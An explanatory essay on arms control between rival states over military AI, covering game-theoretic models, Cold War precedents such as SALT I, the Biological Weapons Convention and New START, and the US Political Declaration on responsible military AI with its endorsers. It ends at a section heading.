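# Arms control with rival states on military AI, and the limits of working only with like-minded states

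## Arms control between rivals: the basic ideas

In arms control, states agree to limit how they develop, hold or use weapons. The limits may be numerical, such as a cap on warheads, or rules of behaviour, such as a ban on bombing undefended towns. Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use, and it covers much more than weapons. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) traces its history from a program that the United States developed in the late 1980s to plan the transport of people and supplies. The later examples include Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli systems that process satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage for targeting. The paper found no global agreement on military AI, only overlapping, non-binding frameworks. States that already agreed with one another wrote most of the existing rules. The United States, China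 and Russia, which have the most to fear from each other's forces, have agreed on very little.

Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), credits the most widely used definition to Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, two American strategists who wrote in 1961 that a country's military relation with its potential enemies "is not one of pure conflict and opposition". Both sides want to avoid an unwanted war, to spend less on preparing for one, and to limit the damage if it comes. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, points out how strange this sounded at the time. Anyone could accept that Washington and Moscow had some common interests, but Schelling and Halperin placed the common interest in military policy itself, where the conflict looked sharpest. Arms control is therefore chiefly between rivals, meaning states that plan for possible war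 with each other. Britain does not need a treaty limiting French missiles, because it does not plan for a war with France.

Governments can use several instruments. A treaty binds its parties in international law. A political declaration is a public statement of intent that creates no legal duty. A confidence-building measure, such as a hotline or advance notice of an exercise, lowers the risk that one side misreads the other. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, distinguish such measures from arms control because they work through openness and cooperation and set no limits on weapons. Like-minded states are those, usually allies and partners, that already share a position and draft or endorse a text together.

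*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) reviewed attempts at arms control from ancient prohibitions on poison onward and concluded that an agreement's legal status has little or no bearing on its success. Governments bombed undefended cities in the Second World War in breach of binding rules, but they have kept to informal arrangements such as the Australia Group, which restricts exports useful for chemical and biological weapons. States keep to agreements mostly because they fear the other side will respond in kind. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, by Lamberth and Scharre, cites James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always drew violations from the other. A declaration should therefore be judged less by whether it is binding than by whether the states whose conduct matters have a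 reason to keep to it.

### Restrain or build: a game with two states

A simple game illustrates those reasons. Two states, A and B, each decide whether to build a new weapon or hold back, without knowing what the other will choose. The numbers below show how much each state likes each outcome, with A's number first and higher numbers better.

| | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
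| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B shows restraint, A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by building. If B builds, A gets 1 by showing restraint and 2 by building. A therefore does better by building, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both build and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both showed restraint. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A signed promise doesn't change these payoffs, so A still gains by building while B keeps its word.

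Repetition can change the result. Suppose the states face the same choice every year, and each holds back until it catches the other building, then builds for good. Suppose also that each government values next year's payoff at 80 per cent of this year's. Keeping the bargain forever is then worth 15. Cheating is worth 12 if the other side discovers it after one year (4 in the first year, then 2 every year after), 13.6 if discovery takes two years, 14.9 if it takes three, and 15.9 if it takes four, at which point cheating is worth more than keeping the bargain. With a discount factor *d* and a delay of *k* years before discovery, these payoffs support restraint only when *d* to the power *k* is at least one half. An agreement in a prisoner's dilemma therefore needs verification, a way for each party to check that the other is keeping it, and the checking has to be quick enough that the response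 outweighs the gain from cheating.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) builds a much fuller model of this kind for a pause in frontier AI development, which is not specifically military. Both countries gain if both pause, but a country that pauses alone is exposed, so mutual racing is also an equilibrium, in which neither side gains by being the only one to stop. The pause holds only while each country has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. That time shrinks during the pause because computing power keeps growing and a cheat could use it. In Gan's main example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to under 6 over two years, and cooperation can no longer be sustained after about 19 months. These figures depend on assumed national payoffs and a scenario of AI progress, so they are an illustration of the mechanism, not a forecast.

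Now change the payoffs slightly, so that each state likes mutual restraint best of all.

| | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A builds** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If A is sure that B will show restraint, A will too, since it gets 4 instead of 3 and has no temptation to cheat. But if A expects B to build, A builds, since it gets 2 instead of 1. Game theorists call this the stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but may each run off after a rabbit.

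A's best choice depends on the probability *p* that B restrains. Restraint gives A an average of 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), and building gives 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is the better choice when *p* is above one half. If being the only unarmed state is a catastrophe, worth −5 instead of 1, the threshold rises to seven eighths. Two governments that both sincerely prefer restraint could then each be 80 per cent confident that the other will restrain and still both build. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) argues that this fear of being exploited most strongly drives the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes for its own safety leave others less safe.

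An agreement can do far more in a stag hunt, and a modest one may be enough. A public statement, a hotline or a shared definition of the weapon can raise *p* above the threshold without any penalty for cheating, because neither side wants to cheat. But an agreement cannot raise *p* to 1 because, as Jervis notes, leaders cannot bind their successors, and a state content with the present order may not stay so.

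Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, adds two cases that are easy to overlook because they aren't puzzling. In deadlock, at least one state prefers a race to mutual restraint, so no deal is possible, however well drafted. In harmony, each state would restrain itself whatever the others did, so no deal is needed. Oye advises suspecting deadlock when states are in conflict, and harmony when they cooperate, before looking for more complex explanations.

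Both warnings apply to AI. A state that expects a lead in AI to bring a lasting, decisive advantage may be in deadlock with its rival. Daley (2026) makes this point about monitoring between Washington and Beijing in *Proving the Negative*, arguing that the laggard might welcome it but the leader would have no incentive to take part, and that better verification cannot create a missing shared interest. Agreements among like-minded states are often close to harmony. They are easy to sign partly because they require little beyond what the signatories would have done anyway. They may still be worth having, since a common text can spread definitions and habits that others later adopt. Lamberth and Scharre defend American policy statements on military AI on roughly these grounds, while granting that such statements will not constrain how other states develop the technology.

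### When arms control has succeeded

The payoffs are inputs to the game, and Scharre and Lamberth try to explain where they come from. They count arms control as successful when it restrains what states actually do, and they explain success by its desirability and feasibility.

Desirability is a weapon's military value set against its perceived horror. Horror includes cruel injuries, harm to civilians, and the danger that a weapon will upset a political order or make a crisis more likely to end in war. Military value usually matters more than horror. Nuclear weapons are plainly more horrible than poison gas, yet states have largely given up gas and kept nuclear weapons because they are uniquely effective. Gas also has military value, since the mere threat of it forces an enemy to fight in masks, which restrict sight and breathing and spoil aim. Most states decided that this advantage was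 not worth the suffering and the near certainty of retaliation.

Feasibility is whether states that want restraint can achieve it, and it depends first on clear rules. Soldiers on both sides can recognise a simple rule such as "no gas", while rules that permit a weapon in some circumstances and forbid it in others have tended to collapse in wartime. States can also evade a badly drawn rule. Before the First World War, they banned gas only when it was delivered by projectiles, and Germany began its large-scale use of chlorine by releasing it from canisters. States must also be able to comply. Britain and Germany both began the Second World War hoping to spare cities, and the restraint held until August 1940, when German bombers strayed off target and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the Blitz followed.

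Each side must also be able to check whether the other is complying, through inspectors or its own intelligence, although the openness that reassures a rival can also show it where to strike. Arms control is easier when fewer states need to take part, as in the Cold War, when two governments held most of the relevant power. Scharre and Lamberth, drawing on the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, argue that a ban is hard to call a success if most of the world ratifies it but the states that make or use the weapon do not. In assessing agreements on military AI, who signs therefore matters more than how many do.

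The framework is an interpretation of history, and its weakness is that horror and military value are hard to measure apart from the outcomes they are supposed to explain. Scharre and Lamberth admit this about the ban on lasers designed to blind permanently. The ban has held well, but they say it is not obvious why blinding a soldier is worse than killing one. More usefully, they observe that the ban forbids a purpose and does not restrict the laser's technical characteristics. It therefore did not depend on predicting how lasers would develop, and armies kept the "dazzlers" that blind only for a moment.

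### What makes AI awkward

AI does poorly on most of these counts. It is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a submarine, so "no AI" is not a clear rule in the way that "no gas" is. Scharre and Lamberth compare it to a pledge of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century, which would have left unclear whether civilian railways could carry troops. Much of what armies want from AI is also mundane, such as predicting when an engine will need repair, and does not provoke the revulsion that mustard gas does. AI's commercial value also makes limits harder to agree on. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that even if states overcame their military competition, economic competition would keep driving development. Nuclear negotiators faced much less of this pressure.

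Private companies design the leading AI chips and train the leading models, whereas states ran the nuclear programmes themselves. Mishra and colleagues report that Google, Meta and OpenAI at first barred military use of their models and later lifted the restriction, which lets smaller states license capabilities they could not afford to build. An arms control agreement would therefore need the cooperation of more actors. A government may also be promising restraint on behalf of firms whose technical choices it only partly controls.

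Software is also hard to inspect. A "smart" missile can look the same as a "dumb" one from the outside, because the difference lies in its code. An inspector who reads the code learns only what it was that day. Lamberth and Scharre stress that a state could install a forbidden capability after the inspectors leave, and that updating software is far quicker than building another missile or an enrichment plant. In terms of the game, a state can cheat quickly while its rival is slow to find out, and restraint fails under those conditions.

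Finally, AI is useful in many weapons and kinds of military work. The same advances in image recognition can help an analyst sort satellite photographs, a drone find a vehicle and a ship avoid a collision. Each use has its own military value and dangers, so a single agreement on "military AI" would have to settle all of them. Many armed forces also regard AI as a decisive technology but do not yet know its full value, which makes states reluctant to give it up.

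AI may still be open to arms control. States regulated poison gas, exploding bullets, submarines and aircraft, with mixed results, without trying to ban chemistry or the internal combustion engine. Where those rules failed, it was rarely because the weapons were hard to define. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible but that limits on particular uses may be possible. That seems right, though states would still face the difficulty of choosing uses that rivals fear more than they want.

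### The exception: advanced chips

The hardware used to train AI does resemble the things arms controllers are used to handling. Developers train the most capable models on thousands of specialised chips running for weeks, in data centres that use a lot of power and are hard to hide. Inspectors can count the chips, customs officers can stop them, and only a few countries control the machinery needed to make the best ones. Lamberth and Scharre add that controls can work even if some chips are smuggled, because a handful is of little use to someone who needs thousands. The United States acted on this logic in October 2022, when it restricted sales of advanced chips to China.

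Two rivals could agree to count each other's chips, and that would be arms control. Withholding chips is different, because one state can do it alone to handicap the other. The encyclopedia entry *Arms Control and Arms Race* calls unilateral arms control "an oxymoron", since the term describes a relationship between parties. Chips are a promising subject for an agreement because they are physical objects, but this also lets the stronger supplier withhold them without an agreement.

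Monitoring chips also works better for some capabilities than for others. Running a trained model takes much less computing power than training it, and a trained model can be copied or stolen, as happened when Meta's LLaMA leaked online. Better methods also steadily reduce the number of chips needed for a given result. From 2012 to 2021, the computing power required to reach a fixed standard of image recognition halved every nine months. Daley points out that reasoning models can gain new abilities by computing for longer when they answer, without a new training run that a monitor could notice. Large training clusters remain the most visible part of the field, but the same cluster may serve a chatbot company and an intelligence agency in the same week, and a rival can't tell from the number of chips which of them is using it.

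## Cold War agreements on new weapons

American and Soviet negotiators had a similar problem in 1969. Satellite images showed how many missile silos the other side had but not how many warheads each missile carried, and that number was about to rise. In May 1972 the two governments signed agreements limiting missiles and missile defences, and a much smaller one on how their warships should behave near each other. A month earlier they had signed a worldwide ban on biological weapons. They reached these agreements while the Soviet Union was arming North Vietnam against American forces.

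### Multiple warheads and SALT I

A MIRV, or multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, lets one missile carry several nuclear warheads and send each to a different target. The United States began flight tests in August 1968. It had stopped building land-based missiles once it had 1,054, and MIRVs were a cheap way to double or triple the number of warheads they carried. MIRVs could also get through the missile defences that the Soviet Union was building around Moscow.

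MIRVs made a crisis more dangerous because they favoured whoever fired first. Suppose each side has 1,000 single-warhead missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying a silo. The attacker can count on destroying only 500 silos, even if it fires every missile. If each missile carries ten warheads, 200 missiles are enough to destroy all 1,000 silos, and the attacker has 800 left.

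A ban on MIRVs had to come before flight testing was complete. Satellites and radar could observe the tests, but afterwards only an inspector on the ground could tell a missile that carried MIRVs from one that did not, and the Soviet Union refused such inspections. By June 1969 the United States had flown seven tests of its land-based version and had scheduled 21 more for the following year. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, proposed to "stop where we are" by freezing missile numbers and banning both MIRVs and missile defences. His agency warned that the Soviet Union could fit eight warheads to each of its largest missiles by 1978.

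President Nixon did not allow Smith to present the plan. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, uses American archives to show that Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger wanted to regain nuclear superiority, or at least keep a technical lead. Congress favoured a ban, so in April 1970 the White House offered one that it expected Moscow to reject. The offer would have stopped testing and deployment but not production, and required inspections on Soviet soil. The Soviet counter-offer would have stopped production and deployment but not testing, without inspections. Each offer protected what its government needed, because the Americans were about to finish testing and could go on stockpiling, while the Soviets had not started testing.

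Kissinger later blamed Moscow for ignoring American hints about a ban. Michael Krepon's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) calls this account "a bit disingenuous" and contrasts it with the memoirs of the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who wrote that the White House had demanded inspections because it knew Moscow could not accept them. Nixon's own outside advisers had told him that American intelligence could monitor a ban without inspectors. Krepon concludes in Arms Control Wonk (2016) that the administration wanted freedom of action and that verification was a secondary concern. The documents support that reading, but they don't prove that Nixon missed a deal. Nobody knows whether Moscow would have accepted Smith's plan, and the Soviet offer would have been very hard to verify.

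The agreements of May 1972, known together as SALT I, limited each side to two missile defence sites and froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The Soviet Union could keep about 1,600 land-based missiles to America's 1,054, and it had a higher ceiling for missiles on submarines. Neither side accepted any limit on warheads. Kissinger told senators that the American lead in warheads would last for the term of the agreement, even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs. But Soviet missiles could carry much heavier loads. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, some saw this as a threat to American missiles even in hardened silos.

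The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in 1973 and deploying them in 1974, and then added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. Washington now wanted limits, and in May 1973 Kissinger asked the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles while the United States kept the ones it had already deployed. Brezhnev refused. Kissinger privately called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward", according to a transcript that Kieninger quotes. In November 1974 Brezhnev and President Ford agreed on an equal ceiling of 1,320 launchers with MIRVs, far more than either side had when Smith proposed to stop. Kissinger told reporters soon after that he wished he had thought harder about "the implications of a MIRVed world" in 1969 and 1970. But he had described the danger to Nixon in a memo of July 1970, as Arms Control Wonk points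 out.

This history suggests that a state that leads in a military use of AI it values will refuse to limit that use, or will attach terms its rival cannot accept, until the rival has nearly caught up. By then both states will have the technology in service, where it is harder to check. This prediction would be wrong if a leader offered to give up its advantage on terms its rival had already said it could accept.

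### Incidents at sea

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships bumped one another, and their aircraft made threatening passes. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. Naval staffs negotiated in two nine-day sessions, and the US Navy Secretary and the head of the Soviet navy signed the agreement on 25 May 1972. William Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes the quick result to the naval staffs, who kept the discussion practical and away from political attention.

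The Incidents at Sea Agreement set rules for how captains behaved when their ships met. They had to avoid collisions, keep out of the other side's formations, stay at a safe distance when shadowing a ship and announce their manoeuvres with recognised signals. They could not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at passing ships. The two navies reported incidents to each other through their attachés and met every year to review them. A 1973 protocol extended protection to civilian ships. The agreement did not limit how many ships either side could build or where on the high seas it could send them.

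These rules worked because neither navy wanted an accidental collision, although both wanted to keep watching each other. A captain who sees a rival ship turn towards him has to guess whether its crew intends to ram him or only to take photographs. The crew can signal its intentions in time to prevent a mistake. The agreement was less useful when a government wanted a confrontation, because there was no misunderstanding to clear up. In February 1988, for example, two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea, inside waters that Moscow claimed.

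The US and Soviet navies kept meeting even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when the US Senate declined to ratify a second SALT treaty. Their record suggests that rivals can agree on how to handle a weapon well before they can agree to limit it, and that such rules survive bad relations if the people who operate the weapon review them regularly. A similar agreement on AI might set how close an uncrewed boat may come to the other side's ships, without limiting the number of boats. A fair test of such an agreement would be whether the meetings continue during a serious political quarrel.

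### Behavioural arms control in East Asia

In *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia*, Kühn and Williams (2024) build a wider proposal on precedents like this one. They use "behavioural arms control" to mean informal steps that reduce military risk by addressing actions that can lead to escalation, instead of the weapons a state holds. They consider classical nuclear arms control dead because it now has to satisfy three rivals instead of two, AI may not lend itself to that kind of regulation, and partisanship in Congress makes it hard for an American president to conclude a treaty and keep it. They suggest that governments could instead make joint or parallel declarations, as Washington and Moscow did at the end of the Cold War, when each withdrew short-range nuclear weapons without a treaty.

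Kühn and Williams base their case for trying this with China on what Beijing has already accepted. China rejects verifiable limits on its nuclear forces, but it takes part in more than a dozen multilateral arms control regimes and has an agreement with Russia on giving notice of missile launches. A similar agreement with the United States would not require China to reveal the size of its arsenal. Kühn and Williams also suggest discouraging cyberattacks on nuclear command systems and attacks on early-warning satellites early in a crisis, and keeping the handover of nuclear decisions to AI without human oversight from becoming accepted practice. China might also gain standing as a responsible great power, especially among developing countries.

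One difficulty is that somebody has to decide which behaviour counts as responsible, and recent initiatives have come mostly from the United States and its allies. Research on informal institutions suggests that they constrain powerful states less, which is one reason those states like them. South Korea and Australia might also fear that China would use bilateral talks to divide them from the United States, and China may not be interested.

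China's stated preference for "crisis prevention" over "crisis management" is perhaps the most serious obstacle. Kühn and Williams read it as a complaint about American naval patrols near China. During the Cold War, the Soviet navy also sailed far from home, in the Mediterranean and the Atlantic, so safety rules protected both sides' ships. Near China's coast, usually only the American ships are far from home, and Beijing may see such rules mainly as a way to make American patrols easier. Rules of behaviour therefore look more promising where both sides face similar risks, such as a false alarm in a nuclear warning system.

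### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention was a binding treaty, but like an informal pledge, it left each government unsure whether others were complying. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect in 1975, and nearly every state has since joined. Its parties may not develop, produce or stockpile biological agents and toxins except for peaceful purposes, and they must destroy any weapons they have. But the convention provided no inspectors. A government that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

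Nixon had already ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, although the United States was well advanced in the field. At the time, he was fighting to keep MIRVs. Biological weapons were unpredictable in battle, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The prediction from SALT I, that a technological lead hinders a limit, therefore holds only when the leading state values the weapon.

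The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its own programme, much of it within Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. In the numerical example given earlier, cheating became worthwhile once discovery took four years. Discovery of the Soviet programme took far longer, and even when American officials suspected a violation, the United States did not restart its own programme. Nobody could check whether either side was complying, and Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

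Lamberth and Scharre count the ban on biological weapons among the successes of arms control. That is reasonable for the many states that never built such weapons, and the treaty helped to make the weapons disreputable, but it is too generous for the Soviet Union, which had the largest programme and violated the treaty through most of its first two decades. Governments later tried to add inspections, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose defence and commercial secrets. Vaccine and weapons factories can use much of the same equipment, so inspecting them poses a problem similar to inspecting military software.

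The Soviet case suggests that a promise nobody verifies will not restrain a state that wants the weapon and expects to keep it hidden. This conclusion would be weaker if a state wanted a forbidden AI capability, could have built it in secret, and was found years later to have kept its word.

### Does a deal require equals?

One objection to these precedents is that the United States and the Soviet Union bargained as rough equals, while China sees itself as the weaker nuclear power. In February 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that China's nuclear strength was "by no means at the same level" as that of the United States or Russia, and that China would not join disarmament negotiations for the time being.

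Soviet behaviour in the 1960s supports the objection on numerical limits. In 1964, when the Soviet Union was behind, it rejected an American proposal for a freeze. In 1967 President Johnson pressed the Soviet premier to begin talks, but the premier kept changing the subject. The United States then had 1,054 land-based missile launchers, and American officials expected the Soviet Union to have at most about 550 by mid-1968. Kieninger concludes that Soviet leaders wanted to negotiate only after they had reached parity. China's position today is much the same, which implies that it may become more willing to discuss limits after it has built many more weapons.

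The objection is weaker against agreements that don't fix a ratio of forces. The Soviet Union accepted a hotline in 1963 and the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, when it was still behind in long-range missiles. The rules on naval incidents did not depend on equal fleets. Even SALT I, which gave each side the same number of missile defence sites, left the Soviet Union with more launchers and the United States with more warheads. The choice of what to count helped the negotiators reach a bargain.

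In *The 700 Club*, Lewis (2026) applies the same idea to the three powers today, proposing that each pledge to deploy no more than 700 long-range missiles and heavy bombers, the limit in the expired New START treaty. His figures show how much it matters what a limit counts.

| | Warheads in stockpile | Deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,748 (2023) | 659 (2022) |
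| Russia | about 4,600 (2026) | 540 (2022) |
| China | more than 600 (2026) | about 492 (2025) |

China has about a sixth as many warheads as the United States but three quarters as many missiles and bombers. Loading every empty silo would bring its missile and bomber total to about 642, still under the limit of 700. No state would have to dismantle anything, and the missiles and bombers could be counted by satellite. The pledge has the same weakness as SALT I, since it does not limit the number of warheads. Lewis accepts this and presents the pledge as a way to gain time for talks.

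Inequality is therefore a strong reason to doubt an early cap on Chinese warheads, but it gives little reason to reject rules of behaviour. Such rules face a different difficulty, because neither Moscow nor Beijing now wants to keep arms control separate from other disputes, as the American and Soviet navies did in 1972. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* cites Russia's refusal to discuss arms control apart from its wider relations with Washington, and China's decision in 2024 to suspend nuclear talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions.

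### What remains after New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Unlike SALT I, it capped warheads as well as launchers, and it required inspections and regular exchanges of data to verify compliance. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, citing American support for Ukraine, and stopped sending data. The United States then did the same. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no binding cap on the two countries' long-range nuclear forces for the first time since 1972.

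In September 2025, President Putin offered to respect New START's main limits informally for another year. President Trump called this a good idea, but Washington never formally replied (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Six days after the treaty expired, the Russian foreign minister told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits for as long as the United States did. American officials want a new agreement that also covers China's growing arsenal and Russia's short-range nuclear weapons.

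Russia's conditional pledge is therefore what remains of the numerical limits, and it includes no inspections or data exchanges. Both countries could exceed the old caps fairly quickly. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load nuclear weapons onto its bombers within days or weeks and could realistically add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines over many months. If both sides loaded everything they could, their deployed arsenals might nearly double, though the federation thinks this highly unlikely. New START also barred each side from interfering with the satellites the other used to monitor it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now* warned that this rule would lapse with the treaty. Any pledge without inspectors, including the one Lewis proposes, would depend on those satellites.

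The American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The next day, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, called this a possible starting point but saw no grounds to expect negotiations soon, either with Washington alone or with Washington and Beijing together, according to Lenta.ru's *Рябков оценил возможность продолжения переговоров по ядерному разоружению* (2026). In December, the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reported that the United States was still not negotiating with either country in any format.

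## The US Political Declaration on military AI and the case for like-minded states

The United States based the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy on rules the Pentagon had already written for itself. It then invited other governments to endorse the declaration instead of first bargaining with its rivals. By the end of 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not.

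### From Pentagon policy to The Hague

The oldest of the Pentagon's rules is Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, issued in November 2012 and revised on 25 January 2023. The directive allows weapons that choose and attack their own targets, but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials say the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the setting. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles may need less human involvement in each shot than a drone searching a town for vehicles. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

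It also had broader rules for AI. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), in the American Journal of International Law, traces the declaration to five ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020 and NATO largely copied in 2021. Some of the wording hardly changed between the principles and the declaration. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, link the declaration's paragraph on bias to the Pentagon's principle on "equitable" AI, and cite the directive's two reviews as an example of the senior oversight the declaration calls for. Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, helped develop the text.

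Three weeks after the Pentagon revised its directive, the State Department presented the declaration in The Hague, at the first summit on responsible military AI. Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, said "We invite all states to join us", according to Reuters' *US issues declaration on responsible use of AI in the military* (2023). No state publicly joined at first, and CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) described the United States as "largely speaking alone". Campaigners for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons were hostile, and an official of Stop Killer Robots called the text an attempt to undermine their work. The State Department spent the next nine months consulting other governments and rewriting it.

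### What endorsers promise

The first version of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* had twelve statements, and the November 2023 version has ten measures and six commitments. Inside Unmanned Systems printed the twelve statements in full in *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*.

| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
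|---|---|---|
| Principles | Adopt, publish and apply principles for military AI | Adopt and apply the declaration's own principles |
| Law | Take "effective" steps, such as legal reviews, to keep the use of AI lawful | Take "appropriate" steps, and consider using AI to protect civilians |
| Nuclear weapons | Keep humans in control of actions critical to nuclear decisions | No mention |
| Senior oversight | Senior officials oversee all high-consequence uses | Senior officials oversee such uses "effectively and appropriately" |
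| Bias | Take deliberate steps against unintended bias | Take proactive steps against it |
| Care | Appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment | Appropriate care |
| Records | Auditable methods, data and documents | The same, for audit by the state's own defence personnel |
| Training | Users understand what a system can and cannot do | The same, and users learn not to trust it blindly |
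| Purpose | Explicit, well-defined uses | The same |
| Testing | Rigorous tests throughout a system's life | The same |
| Failures | Build in the ability to switch off a misbehaving system | Adopt suitable safeguards, with a switch-off as one example |
| Exports | Discuss how to apply these practices to exports | No mention |

Under the six commitments, endorsers will carry out the measures, publicly declare their support, release "appropriate information" about what they have done, back other efforts to keep military AI lawful, keep meeting to refine the text, and encourage other states to join. The commitments are not legally binding, and the text includes no deadlines, inspections or penalties.

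The Declaration's scope is very wide. Steene and Jenks say that "military AI capabilities" include payroll software and programs that help to choose officers for promotion, as well as weapons. The commitment to reduce bias therefore covers only *unintended* bias, since an army may deliberately favour candidates who speak a needed language. They also say that the paragraph on auditing gives nobody outside a state's defence establishment a right to inspect. Internal audits may help an army to catch its own mistakes, but a rival cannot use them to check whether the army keeps its promises.

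Most of the changes made the text easier to sign. The revision made the ability to switch systems off an example rather than a requirement, and it dropped the phrase about human judgment that is central to Directive 3000.09. A few changes made the text more demanding. It now includes the passage on protecting civilians and the warning about blind trust in machines, and it asks endorsers for some public account of what they have done.

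### Why the nuclear passage disappeared

The February text repeated a promise that the United States, Britain and France had made in 2022, to keep humans in control of every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. The State Department removed it from the November version. Jenkins said that many governments had welcomed the statement, but that the link between AI and nuclear weapons needed much more discussion, and that the department did not want it to become "a stumbling block for States to endorse". Breaking Defense took the removal as a sign of how hard it is to get any consensus on the issue, since some countries could not accept even this promise.

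Those countries did not necessarily want machines to launch nuclear weapons. Palayer and Bruun (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report that some states read the passage as legitimising nuclear weapons. A rule about who may decide to use a weapon implies that somebody may use it. Five of the states that endorsed the November version (Austria, Ireland, Malawi, Malta and San Marino) belong to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. Their membership fits this explanation but doesn't show that any of the five raised the objection.

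The deletion did not cancel the promise of 2022, which the three governments had made separately, but it removed the part of the declaration that mattered most between rivals. A year later the American and Chinese presidents affirmed much the same principle, so Beijing could accept the sentence that had been an obstacle for America's partners. States without nuclear weapons gain little from promising to control them, while Washington and Beijing each have reason to fear a launch that no human on the other side decided on. A text that suits fifty partners can therefore be quite different from one that would make two rivals safer.

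### Who endorsed it, and what they did next

The rewritten text attracted support quickly. Steene and Jenks count 32 endorsers on 1 November 2023, when Vice President Harris announced the first group. By the middle of the month, the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) listed 45 states besides the United States. The total was 51 in January 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new responsible AI declaration* (2024), and 58 at the end of that year, according to Palayer and Bruun. More states joined in those two weeks of November than in the next thirteen months.

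About two thirds of the 45 states on the November list were formal American allies. Twenty-eight belonged to NATO, and Australia, Japan and South Korea have defence treaties with the United States. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, was proud that the endorsers were "not just the usual suspects". This is partly true, since the list also includes Libya, Malawi, Morocco and Singapore, and Bahrain and Ukraine joined within a few months.

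The states absent from the declaration included China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and India. TheBlaze's *U.S. to hold a meeting with dozens of allies* adds Brazil, Saudi Arabia and Israel. Israel's absence shows that the declaration had gaps even among close American partners already using AI in war. Its Lavender and Gospel systems are among the best-known uses of AI in choosing targets.

In March 2024 the State Department brought the endorsers together for two days in Maryland. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) puts attendance at 161 people from 60 countries, 14 of which came as observers without having endorsed the text. According to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024), they set up three working groups for the following year:

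- The United States and Bahrain led a group on assurance, which covered defined uses, testing, and safeguards such as a switch-off.
- Canada and Portugal led one on accountability, which dealt with training, documentation and the care that personnel take.
- Austria led one on oversight, which took up legal reviews, the role of senior officials and unintended bias.

The participants also studied the Pentagon's online Responsible AI Toolkit, which helps officials turn general principles into checks on a particular system. In October 2024 endorsers described their work at a public side event at the United Nations. The meetings were private, which American officials considered an advantage because governments could speak about their difficulties. The privacy also makes the results hard to judge, because endorsement alone doesn't show whether an army has rewritten its testing rules or only sent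 two delegates to Maryland.

### The declaration under the Trump administration

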